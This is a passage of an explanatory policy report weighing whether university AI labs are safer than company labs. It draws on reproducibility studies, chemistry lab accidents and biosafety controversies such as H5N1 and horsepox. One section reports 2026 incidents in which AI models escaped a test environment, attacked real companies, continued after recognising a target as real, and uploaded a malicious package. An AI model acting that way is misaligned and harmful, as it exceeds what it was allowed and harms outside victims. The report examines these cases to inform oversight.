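| 22 AI papers | Repeating the experiments from what the authors shared | 6 of 7 reproduced with code and data, 5 of 15 with data only |
| 1,463 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers | Running the authors' code with AI help | 70.3 percent reproduced |

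In Wang and colleagues' test, missing files and broken code blocked another 12.7 percent of the results, and for 12.5 percent the code ran but gave different numbers. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible AI papers rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. They applied the success rates from the 22-paper study to the whole field, but that study included only seven papers with code. Six of those seven attempts succeeded, so the true success rate for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 97 percent.

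*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites a large analysis in which only 14 percent of repeated scores matched the original exactly, and 59 percent of reproductions came out worse than the original. Random variation between training runs explains some of these failures, but chance would raise a score about as often as it lowered it. The imbalance suggests that some researchers report their luckier runs. Competition is a plausible cause, though the figures don't show why they do it.

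None of these studies measured safety. They cover wrong or fragile results, so we can't infer from them how often AI researchers skip tests for dangerous abilities or publish models they have doubts about. The closest evidence is *That's important, but* (2023), an interview study of how computer scientists anticipate the unintended consequences of their work. Many said that academia rewards publishing more papers rather than ethical reflection, and they usually moved fast even when they hoped to slow down. Interviews can't establish that this led to any harm, or that company researchers behave better, but researchers who have no time to think about misuse are unlikely to test for it.

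### The pressure to release everything

AI researchers share code far more often than they did a decade ago. Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share of experimental papers offering code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024. The models counted any paper that mentioned a link to code, so the true share may be lower. Wang and colleagues found that only 241 of 742 highly rated ICML 2026 papers had code and were not purely theoretical.

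Conference rules allow researchers to be cautious about what they release. The NeurIPS checklist, which *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) reprints, does not require authors to release code. Authors who introduce a new model must give other researchers some way to use or rebuild it, but they can host the model themselves and restrict access to registered users. The rules also do not seem to have created the habit of sharing. Coakley and colleagues found that sharing was already spreading before the conferences introduced checklists, and that the checklists did not measurably speed it up.

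Custom and cost probably matter more. Wernick and Meding (2026) note in their paper on the European research exemptions that NeurIPS encourages authors to publish their models and code. Other researchers expect it too. Hosting a model safely means paying for chips and screening users for as long as anyone wants access. Uploading the weights to a public site costs almost nothing, so a lab with little money has a reason to choose the riskier option.

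Companies face this pressure too. Coakley and colleagues compared how well papers documented their methods in 378 combinations of year, conference and type of information. Papers with at least one company author did better in 200 and purely academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study covered only published papers and did not count released weights. A company can also choose to publish nothing about its most valuable model, which few academics could do without hurting their careers.

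Fuller disclosure also reduces the skill that others need to repeat the work. Wang and colleagues turned each paper's code into a package with repaired software, setup instructions and a guide. With these packages, AI agents reproduced 92.6 percent of the results that people had reproduced, up from 76.4 percent with the original code. The gap between the best and worst of the four AI models shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. This is clearly good for most research, but the same kind of package for removing a model's safeguards, or for a model that designs viruses, would help people who could not have done the work themselves.

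### Openness, reviewers and tenure as protection

Openness helps people find faults. Kapoor and Narayanan needed the data and code to find the errors in the civil-war studies, which they point out nobody could have detected from the papers alone. Published weights similarly let outsiders test a model for dangers that its developers missed. But openness only helps if someone does the checking, which brings little credit. When NeurIPS ran a reproducibility challenge in 2019, only 173 of the conference's 1,427 accepted papers were entered, according to *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026).

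Timing is a bigger problem, because published weights can't be withdrawn once outsiders find a danger in them. Labs could get much of the benefit of openness by giving a few outside testers access before publishing the weights.

Reviewers are another possible protection, since they can refuse to accept a paper until its authors take more care, but they are not very consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Neither experiment tested whether reviewers notice dangers, but a subtle risk is probably harder to agree on than a paper's quality, which reviewers are already trying to judge.

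Reviewers can enforce a clear rule. In 2026, ICLR's organizers used software to search submissions for references to papers that do not exist, had at least three people check each flagged submission, and rejected those confirmed to contain made-up references. They could spot a missing risk assessment almost as easily, though a careless one would be harder to spot. Rejection withholds credit from the authors, but it usually can't prevent a paper's release, because many authors have already posted a preprint and ICLR makes rejected papers public at the end of the process.

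Tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious reasons, lets some professors publish slowly. They can spend six months on safety tests, or decide never to release a model, and still have a job. This gives them an advantage over a startup that has to satisfy investors before its money runs out.

But doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the work in a typical lab, and they don't have tenure. *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* (2022), about research on language technology, reports that many junior researchers feel pressure to publish many papers, and that applicants for doctoral places struggle to find a supervisor without several relevant papers. A student who graduates in the spring may not be willing to wait six months to publish, even if the professor is, so a considerate professor might publish sooner for the student's sake. Junior researchers also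 have limited control over a lab's decisions. ICLR's organizers kept their limit as high as 20 papers partly because junior authors can't always decide which papers their supervisor joins.

One participant in *That's important, but* thought new students tend to care more about consequences, perhaps because of ethics classes. That may make them more willing to raise a concern, but a student who delays a paper still bears most of the burden.

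### Company money, computing and models

Many university AI labs have ties to companies, which weakens the argument that their motives set them apart from commercial labs. Stanford HAI counted six notable models that universities helped to build in 2025, and companies were partners in five of them. A lab with such ties may face commercial pressure as well as competition for credit, although a company partner can also bring safety staff and tests that the university lacks.

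Joint appointments are the most direct tie. Yann LeCun, for example, was a professor at New York University while leading AI research at Meta, and Geoffrey Hinton kept a post at the University of Toronto while working at Google. The NeurIPS conference tells authors to list every affiliation, even consulting that takes 20 percent of their time, so that it can keep people with conflicts of interest from reviewing one another's work. A regulator deciding whether a lab is non-commercial could ask for the same list.

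A professor who also works for an AI company may choose university projects that suit the company's plans, and may feel pressure to finish them before a product launch. The professor may also know how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and teach students to do it. But the company's safeguards cover university work only if someone chooses to apply them. Its security team does not guard the university's servers, and its release committee has no authority over what students upload.

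Companies also fund university research directly. In 2026 the University of California, Los Angeles, started a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies, according to a student's opinion column in the Daily Bruin, *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). The columnist adds that some of the university's computer science labs work with Amazon and Coco Robotics, and warns that corporate competition could lead researchers to overlook risks, but gives no example of this happening at the university. Chip research is also very different from training a dangerous model.

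A sponsor can affect a lab's safety work without asking anyone to be careless. If next year's funding depends on this year's results, safety tests the sponsor did not request will compete for time with the work it is paying for. Some sponsors also want to review papers before publication or keep software private. These restrictions are bad for open science, but they can reduce the pressure to disclose and keep a risky model off the internet, even if the company only wants to protect its investment.

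Donated computing and model access reach far more labs than joint appointments do, because few academics can pay for these resources themselves. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programs that offer AI models or computing to academic researchers, six of them run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Two others, at Toronto and Stanford, hand out credits for Anthropic's Claude models and Google's cloud. These programs make labs dependent on companies that can end the offer. A lab that studies faults in a company's models might hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, though the programs' terms don't show whether this happens.

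Model access is also the company tie most likely to bring safeguards. When a lab uses a model on a company's servers, the model keeps its safety training, and the company can watch for misuse and close the account. Anthropic has a verification program for life-science organizations that want specialized access. A lab that downloads open weights has none of these protections unless it builds them. So a university lab using a company's hosted model may be safer than an independent one, at least while it stays within the company's limits.

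It is less clear who is responsible for what the lab does. In two AI-assisted readings of the program terms, Lavinda found that five to seven of the ten programs did not specify who was liable for use of the models, or for the actions of people whom the award holder added to the account. Six did not specify how long access would last. If a professor gives 20 students access, the professor and the company may each assume that the other is watching for misuse.

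Spin-outs give researchers a personal stake in sales. Xaira Therapeutics launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion to develop drugs, drawing on protein-design models from David Baker's lab at the University of Washington. Laws differ on whether a spin-out takes over the university's duties, but commercial pressure can start before there is a company to regulate. Once researchers plan to sell a model, they have a reason to finish it before a rival does and to keep its weights secret. Secrecy makes misuse by outsiders less likely, but it leaves fewer people able to check the model for dangers.

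## Safety in university and company laboratories

University chemistry labs show no sign of being safer than company labs, though they should be safer if profit were the main reason people cut corners. Chemistry is a good field for this comparison because chemists in both places handle many of the same hazardous substances. University researchers report taking fewer precautions, but nobody has accident records good enough to show how much harm results.

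### What researchers say they do

Imke Schröder and colleagues (2016) surveyed researchers in universities, government and industry about their safety habits. The table shows three of the results, as summarized in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020).

| Precaution | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of their work | 18 percent | 36 percent | 43 percent |
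| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66 percent | 73 percent | 87 percent |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61 percent | 76 percent | 83 percent |

The government figures matter most for the premise about motive, because government labs generally don't sell their results either, yet their researchers reported more precautions than academics on all three measures and were closer to industry than to universities on two of them. Whether a lab seeks profit therefore probably doesn't explain why academics are less careful. Training doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since Kansas State University notes that it was similar in all three groups.

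These are self-reports, and Ménard and Trant warn that respondents may exaggerate how careful they are. That would create a false gap only if company researchers exaggerated more than academics. They might, because a company can discipline someone who admits to breaking a safety rule.

In a 2012 survey of almost 2,400 researchers, most of them academics, 85 percent agreed that their lab had taken appropriate measures to protect people, according to Lab Manager's *Closing the Gap Between Industrial and Laboratory Safety Practices*. But only 7 percent said nobody in their lab ever worked alone, and 40 percent disagreed that a supervisor regularly checked that people were working safely.

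### The claim that universities are 11 times more dangerous

Lab Manager also repeated a much stronger claim, that researchers are 11 times as likely to be injured in academic labs as in industrial ones. The claim comes from a 2013 letter in Chemical & Engineering News by executives of Dow Chemical, Corning and DuPont, who attributed it to statistics from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator.

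The journalist Jyllian Kemsley asked how the figure had been calculated. The chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2013) recounted in *A very good point by Jyllian Kemsley* that it compared the injury rate of whole academic institutions, including their groundskeepers and dining halls, with that of Dow. *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016) reproduces the editor's note that the magazine eventually added, calling the figure inaccurate.

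Dow also had an unusually good safety record. Bruce Backus oversaw safety at Washington University in St. Louis. In *Source of the OSHA statement* (Backus, 2016), a message to a mailing list for chemical safety specialists, he pointed out that by the same method, the labs of DuPont and Corning, whose executives had signed the letter, were three to five times more dangerous than an "industrial lab". He added that his university's labs had a much lower injury rate than the university as a whole.

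An older claim is that the accident rate in academic labs is 10 to 50 times the industrial rate. Members of the same mailing list traced it from a 1995 handbook to James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute, who said it was an estimate. Kaufman told Backus that he had based it on surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s.

Injury rates for whole sectors, by contrast, were nearly equal. In *Source of the OSHA statement*, Wood-Black (2016) passed on a message from Edward Chainani, a safety engineer at the University of Illinois, who found 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in American chemical manufacturing in 2014 and 2.1 in private education. But the education figure includes schoolteachers and the manufacturing figure includes factory workers, so the comparison is as weak a guide to lab safety as the executives' letter.

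### Why nobody knows the real rates

Ménard and Trant found no university, regulator or professional body that had collected yearly counts of academic lab accidents. The US Chemical Safety Board had recorded 120 accidents in academic research labs since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths, but these included only accidents severe enough that universities had to report them. The best study they found covered 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions between 1966 and 1984. Four-fifths happened in teaching labs, and some involved students sucking chemicals into a glass tube by mouth, which chemists no longer do.

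Researchers often do not report accidents to their supervisors. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, between 25 and 38 percent of lab workers had been involved in an accident or injury that nobody reported to the head of the lab. Near misses are even less likely to be recorded.

American labor statistics leave out students unless they are paid for the work, and universities disagree about whether a doctoral student's stipend counts as pay. A student burned in a lab might therefore be missing from figures that would usually include a company technician with the same injury. This means a university lab could be more dangerous than a company lab and still have a lower official injury rate.

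### The death of Sheharbano Sangji

On December 29, 2008, during the winter holiday, a 23-year-old research assistant named Sheharbano Sangji was working at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She was using a plastic syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites in air, when the syringe came apart. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

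The mistakes began well before the fire. The manufacturer's safety instructions were to use a glass syringe and clamp the bottle. According to Ménard and Trant, Patrick Harran, the professor in charge of the lab, said he had not trained Sangji to handle such chemicals. A postdoctoral researcher who may have given her general guidance did not follow the manufacturer's instructions himself and did not believe he had ever read them.

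UCLA had no official policy requiring protective equipment. Its safety officers knew that researchers used it inconsistently but had no power to penalize them. In the previous 14 months, students in other UCLA labs had suffered burns and cuts in two similar accidents while not wearing proper protection. UCLA had not reported either accident to the state's workplace-safety agency.

Prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents, in December 2011, according to the Daily Bruin's *DA reaches settlement with UC Regents in UCLA lab fire case* (2012). The case was thought to be the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic lab. Harran faced four felony counts of willfully violating safety standards and more than four years in prison if convicted.

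In July 2012 prosecutors dropped the charges against the Regents, who agreed to improve safety and endow a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. The Regents also accepted responsibility for the conditions in the lab, according to CBS News' *UC Regents Strike Plea Deal In UCLA Lab Death Case*. To avoid trial, Harran agreed in 2014 to do 800 hours of community service, teach chemistry to inner-city students in the summers and pay $10,000 to a burn center. A judge dismissed the case in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objection.

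Sangji's family considered the deal "a slap on the wrist". Harran and UCLA maintained that she was an experienced chemist who had been trained in the experiment and had chosen not to wear protective gear. The training claim is hard to reconcile with Harran's earlier statement. Even if Sangji did choose not to wear a lab coat, she would have been less likely to make that choice at a university that required one and had someone to enforce the rule.

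After the accident, UCLA inspected labs more often, strengthened its rules on protective equipment and gave lab coats and goggles to thousands of researchers, according to *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015). Merlic's *Analyzing academic laboratory accidents* (2018) reports that the wider University of California greatly increased its safety funding and founded a Center for Laboratory Safety. Merlic lists the accident, the state's inspections and the legal filings among the causes of UCLA's changes, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of punishment contributed.

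Other universities faced no such threat. More than ten years after Sangji's death, Ménard and Trant found no evidence of fundamental change across academic chemistry. They knew of no lab head who had lost a job or a grant because of a poor safety record.

### Why university labs may be less careful

*Safe Science* (2014), a report on academic chemistry by the National Research Council, an American advisory body, attributes poor lab safety mostly to the way universities work. A professor runs a lab much as an owner runs a small business, and does not answer directly to a boss about safety. The department head is usually another professor, who serves for three to five years and then goes back to being a colleague, and so has good reason to avoid a quarrel over safety. The safety office often reports to the people who run the buildings rather than those who run the research. After a 2010 explosion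 at Texas Tech University, investigators found that nobody there was accountable for updating and enforcing the chemical safety plan.

The people who do the experiments in university labs are young and soon leave, so a lab has to keep teaching the same precautions to newcomers. They also depend on their professor for funding and their degrees, which makes it risky to report a hazard or a near miss. The National Research Council describes students under pressure to publish before a competitor does, one of whom said that "time is thesis". Hill and Stein measured the same race to publish first in structural biology, but here the students who are rushing may be handling flammable materials.

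OSHA's rules do not cover every university, and their coverage can depend on whether someone is an employee. Sangji was an employee, and Chemjobber suspected that the case would have gone very differently if she had been a graduate student. But a student at the University of California replied that the university treated its graduate students as employees.

Rules also matter less when nobody enforces them. Another anonymous reader, who described working as an assistant professor, told Chemjobber that four labs in the department had lasers without the required safety interlocks. The safety office knew, the reader said, but administrators had bet that the state's workplace inspectors could not afford to visit. The same office was diligent about labeling chemical containers, because environmental inspectors came every year. This anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it describes an institution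 that responds to the chance of being caught, as one would expect a company to do.

The evidence for these explanations is mostly testimony. When the committee behind *Safe Science* met in 2013, several speakers said that industrial labs were safer, but "little hard data emerged", according to an account quoted by Chemjobber (2013).

Some of the difference may also be unrelated to how universities manage safety. Students are less experienced than company chemists, whose median age in one professional society was 48 in 2010. Academics also try more unfamiliar reactions, while companies often repeat a process they know well. But academics usually work with smaller quantities and less continuously, and AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* credits this with keeping serious accidents rarer than in industry. It adds that a university that has never had a serious accident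 has little reason to review its practices. This problem is much worse for catastrophic risks, because no lab can wait to learn from a first disaster.

### What companies lose by being careless

A company that injures its workers may face fines, higher insurance premiums, lawsuits and lost production, so it has a financial reason to spend money on safety. A university faces some of these costs too, but the professor who runs the lab feels less of the pressure. The lack of a profit motive can therefore remove a reason to be careful as well as a reason to rush.

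This doesn't mean that companies are safer for everyone else. Goggles protect a company's staff, whose injuries it has to pay for. A company may take excellent care of its chemists and still poison a river if it doesn't expect to pay for the damage. One of Chemjobber's readers said that academic labs hardly ever pollute groundwater, which is fair, but they also make far smaller quantities of chemicals. Catastrophic risk falls mostly on outsiders, so the chemistry surveys are better evidence against trusting universities than for trusting companies.

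### AI models that broke out of tests

AI companies have recently had accidents that affected outsiders. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, Anthropic had told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, Anthropic had also wrongly told the model that it had no internet access.

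One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after identifying the system as real. A second, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

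The three incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not detected them either. Anthropic's search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

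Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to model failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the change is a reason not to rely on a lab's first account of its own accident, whether the lab belongs to a university or a company.

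Commercial pressure may have contributed to the lax supervision of these tests, but Anthropic's account does not show that it did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to sell, had a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

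### Why a clean record would prove little

The well-known incidents of 2026 involved companies and a government institute rather than universities. This supports an exemption only if universities were likely to notice such incidents and tell the public about them.

Anthropic's first search found six runs that broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. If 100 university labs each did 1,000 similar runs a year and had incidents at the same rate, they would have about four incidents a year in total. If they noticed one in ten and disclosed half of those, the public would hear of about one every five years. This estimate is only illustrative. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same faulty test, and university labs might isolate their tests better or worse than Anthropic did.

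But universities probably miss more of their incidents than companies do. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. Few university labs could afford a review of that size, and a student may well delete the logs when the paper is finished. Companies also have a more direct reason to look for incidents, because a customer, journalist or regulator may find them first.

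Labs that find an incident may have no duty to report it. New York exempts academic research, and California requires reports only from developers above a compute threshold that university labs do not reach. A professor who discovers that a student's experiment broke into a stranger's server can fix the settings, apologize to the owner and tell nobody else. Most professors would probably mean no harm, but other labs would not learn that they should check their own settings. Anthropic checked its settings after OpenAI's disclosure.

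Chemists have argued for decades about whether university or company laboratories are safer, without the data to settle it. AI researchers risk doing the same, because if a law excused universities from reporting incidents, legislators would lack the evidence they need to judge whether the exemption was safe.

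## Dangerous biology in universities

University biologists have worked on organisms that could kill millions of people, and regulators have tried to supervise such research since the 1970s. AI has no comparable history. Three controversies show why the researchers did the work, who else knew about it in advance, and how much difference oversight made.

### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

In 2011 two university groups reported that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's made a hybrid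 of H5N1 and another flu virus. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports that the hybrid killed none of the ferrets.

Both groups wanted to find out whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic, which some virologists doubted, and to help health officials recognize warning signs in wild strains. Neither had a product to sell, but they had reason to race, because they were working on the same question at the same time and sent their papers to the two most prestigious journals in science. There is no good evidence that the rivalry made either group skip a precaution. A bigger problem for the motive premise is that able scientists with public-spirited reasons chose to make the virus at all.

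The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for the research, as its director confirmed in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), so a government agency knew about it from the start. Safety staff at both universities had also checked the laboratories. But no rule required anyone to ask beforehand whether the results would be too dangerous to publish. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise the government but not stop an experiment, examined the work only when the papers were awaiting publication.

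In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the methods because it considered the public health risk too great, according to MDedge. In February a World Health Organization (WHO) panel instead supported full publication. The American board then considered revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that on March 30 the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision.

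The board had decided that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings might help officials monitor wild viruses. It also had no workable way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterward that the organizers had designed the meeting to produce the reversal. The board was in a weak position in any case, because the experiments were finished and dozens of people already knew the results.

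Flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in their research on January 20, 2012. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they planned to stop for 60 days but did not resume until the following January. This was real restraint, and it delayed their work by about a year. But Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups had already finished the work that would earn them credit, and because the leading laboratories stopped together, nobody had to fear that a rival would get ahead. Scientists find it much easier to stop under those conditions than when they are still competing for a result.

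The firmest legal control came from an export rule not written with flu in mind. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive export and required a license before he could send it to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and received the license. According to the National Academies' *Official Statements*, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use biology on March 29, 2012. The board began its second review the same day.

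### A relative of smallpox made from ordered DNA

In January 2018, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, with Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, reported in PLOS ONE that they had made horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is closely related to smallpox. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century and now officially exists in only two laboratories. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox without access to either laboratory.

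Tonix funded the research because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also had an academic motive. He told *Science* in 2017 that he wanted to end the argument over whether anyone could synthesize a virus of this kind. Without Tonix, the project would have lost that funding, but Evans would still have wanted to prove that the synthesis was possible. That motive is common in universities and has little to do with sales.

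Evans told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, more than a year before publication. The committee noted in its report that the authorities who dealt with the project might not have fully appreciated what it meant to order such DNA from a company. Two journals rejected the paper. PLOS ONE sent it to a committee on dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, argued that the scientific and commercial cases for the project were both weak.

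American rules on federally funded research did not apply to a Canadian laboratory with private money. Canada regulates work with human pathogens regardless of who funds it, but its system mainly ensures that laboratories contain what they handle. A competent group can easily contain horsepox. The danger came from the published knowledge, so the project could pass every safety inspection and still make a smallpox attack somewhat more likely. AI models with open weights pose a similar problem, because a university can secure its servers perfectly and still release the model for anyone to download.

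### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers led by Mohsan Saeed at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus. They had given an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the Omicron variant's spike protein to learn whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. According to Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, the hybrid killed eight of ten mice of an unusually vulnerable type, while the early strain killed all six mice infected with it. The Daily Mail reported a new deadly strain with an "80 percent kill rate".

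The university replied that the experiment had made the virus less dangerous. That was true relative to the early strain, but the hybrid was more dangerous than Omicron, which caused only mild disease in the same mice. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, thought the research valuable but was uneasy about a virus that could evade many antibodies and was more harmful than Omicron. Jesse Bloom of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center considered the risk fairly low, since newer variants had already displaced both parent strains and the hybrid would be unlikely to spread widely if it escaped.

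The university's biosafety committee, which includes local residents, and the Boston Public Health Commission both approved this project in advance, according to *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022) in The Brink, the university's own research magazine. The city has good reason to check, because in 2004 three researchers at the university caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, and the university was slow to report it. Boston later introduced its own rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

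The federal funder had not reviewed the experiment. Emily Erbelding, an official at NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said the group should have told the institute about its plans, according to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*. She said the institute would probably have convened a committee to weigh the risks and benefits. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to disclose them. Federal grants had only helped to develop tools and buy shared equipment.

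In a letter to NIH, Boston University (2022) reviewed the grants acknowledged in the preprint. One had supported infrastructure that supplied some of the cells, and two had paid for instruments in a shared laboratory. The researchers agreed to correct their citations, according to The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request*. The university may have been right about the rules, but the risk of a pathogen escaping does not depend on who funds the experiment.

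Federal officials were not applying the rules consistently either. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that Food and Drug Administration scientists had given mice similar hybrid viruses. The agency said its study fell outside the guidelines because its scientists wanted to understand the virus, not find ways to make it more potent. But scientists' intentions are a poor guide to how dangerous a virus will be. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that any research that might foreseeably enhance such a pathogen needs review.

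### From Asilomar to biosafety committees

Biosafety committees like Boston University's grew out of a voluntary pause in research. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that researchers should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

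NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and required the institutions it funded to set up review committees. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) now has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A researcher describes the organisms and genes involved, and the committee checks the proposed containment, the facilities and the staff's training. It can require changes or withhold approval. Unlike a journal reviewer, it sees many projects before they start.

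Asilomar supports the view that scientists can recognize a danger and act on it. But the scientists there mostly considered accidents and set aside deliberate misuse, which was the main worry about horsepox. NIH could also bind only the institutions it funded, so its guidelines were voluntary for companies without NIH money. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone who did such research there, including Harvard, MIT and private firms. Biotechnology companies still moved to the city, which suggests that they could accept clear rules.

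The guidelines still apply only to work with engineered or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026 NIH proposed extending them to toxins, natural organisms that cause human disease, and other biological hazards, according to a comparison from NIH (2026). Many universities' committees already reviewed such work, but NIH's guidelines did not require it. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also promises to remove red tape for low-risk research. Comments closed in October, and the new policy is not yet final.

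The committees are becoming easier to check. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of IBC meetings held since June 2025. Institutions must also report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and any exposure in a high-containment laboratory immediately. A similar duty would have helped the chemistry labs that could not establish their own accident rates.

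### Four federal reviews

The H5N1 dispute led to several more federal policies. After safety lapses at government laboratories in 2014, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it adopted a framework for research that might enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. Agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services were supposed to send risky proposals to a review group before funding them.

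The group reviewed four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. NIH reviewers had already judged all four to be good science. Two dated from 2013, and their money had gone to other work because of the 2014 pause, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

Four is a tiny number for an agency that funds tens of thousands of projects. Perhaps few scientists proposed anything that dangerous, or some changed their plans to avoid the review. But the screening also missed projects that deserved a closer look. NIH did not send the group a University of Texas team's proposals for experiments with altered coronaviruses, and it gave Zimmer and Mueller no reason. Outside experts did consider those experiments safer than Boston University's. Officials also didn't usually apply the framework to experiments that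 scientists thought of after receiving a grant, when many of the best ideas arrive.

### How inspectors stopped Texas A&M

The federal program that regulates select agents, a set of dangerous organisms and toxins, has much stronger powers. Anyone in the United States who wants to possess these agents must register with the government, whoever pays for the research. Registered laboratories must accept inspections and report exposures.

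In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, a select agent that causes a lingering fever. The university did not report the infection until April 2007, after a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. The group then obtained documents indicating that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported those exposures either. On June 30, 2007, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the university to stop all its work with select agents. Inspectors found further violations, and the university paid a $1 million fine in 2008.

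The CDC could stop an entire program because it was enforcing a law, whereas the H5N1 board could only give advice. But an outsider, not the inspectors, discovered the infections, using a public-records request that might have failed at a private university. Although the university broke its legal duty to report, that duty still gave the CDC grounds to act once the infections became known.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

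The government has since rewritten its policy on dangerous biology twice. The table lists the main steps since the H5N1 dispute.

| Date | Policy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First dual-use policy | Agencies review research they fund on 15 dangerous agents and toxins |
| September 2014 | Dual-use policy for institutions | Universities set up their own reviews of such research |
| 2017 | Framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | A federal group reviews the riskiest proposals before the health department funds them |
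| May 2024 | Combined policy | Universities and agencies review many more agents and experiments |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Agencies suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government bans funding for dangerous work and creates a body to review borderline projects |

People on both sides of the argument supported the 2024 policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long called for tighter rules, gave it an A minus, though he disliked how little the public would learn about the reviews, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who often warns against impeding useful research, was also largely positive. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy would "vastly" expand the number of agents and experiments needing review and place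 substantial new burdens on institutions.

The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to watch for computational models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen, but it did not require them to review such models. A professor needed permission to build an enhanced virus, but was only encouraged to consider the risks of training a model to design one.

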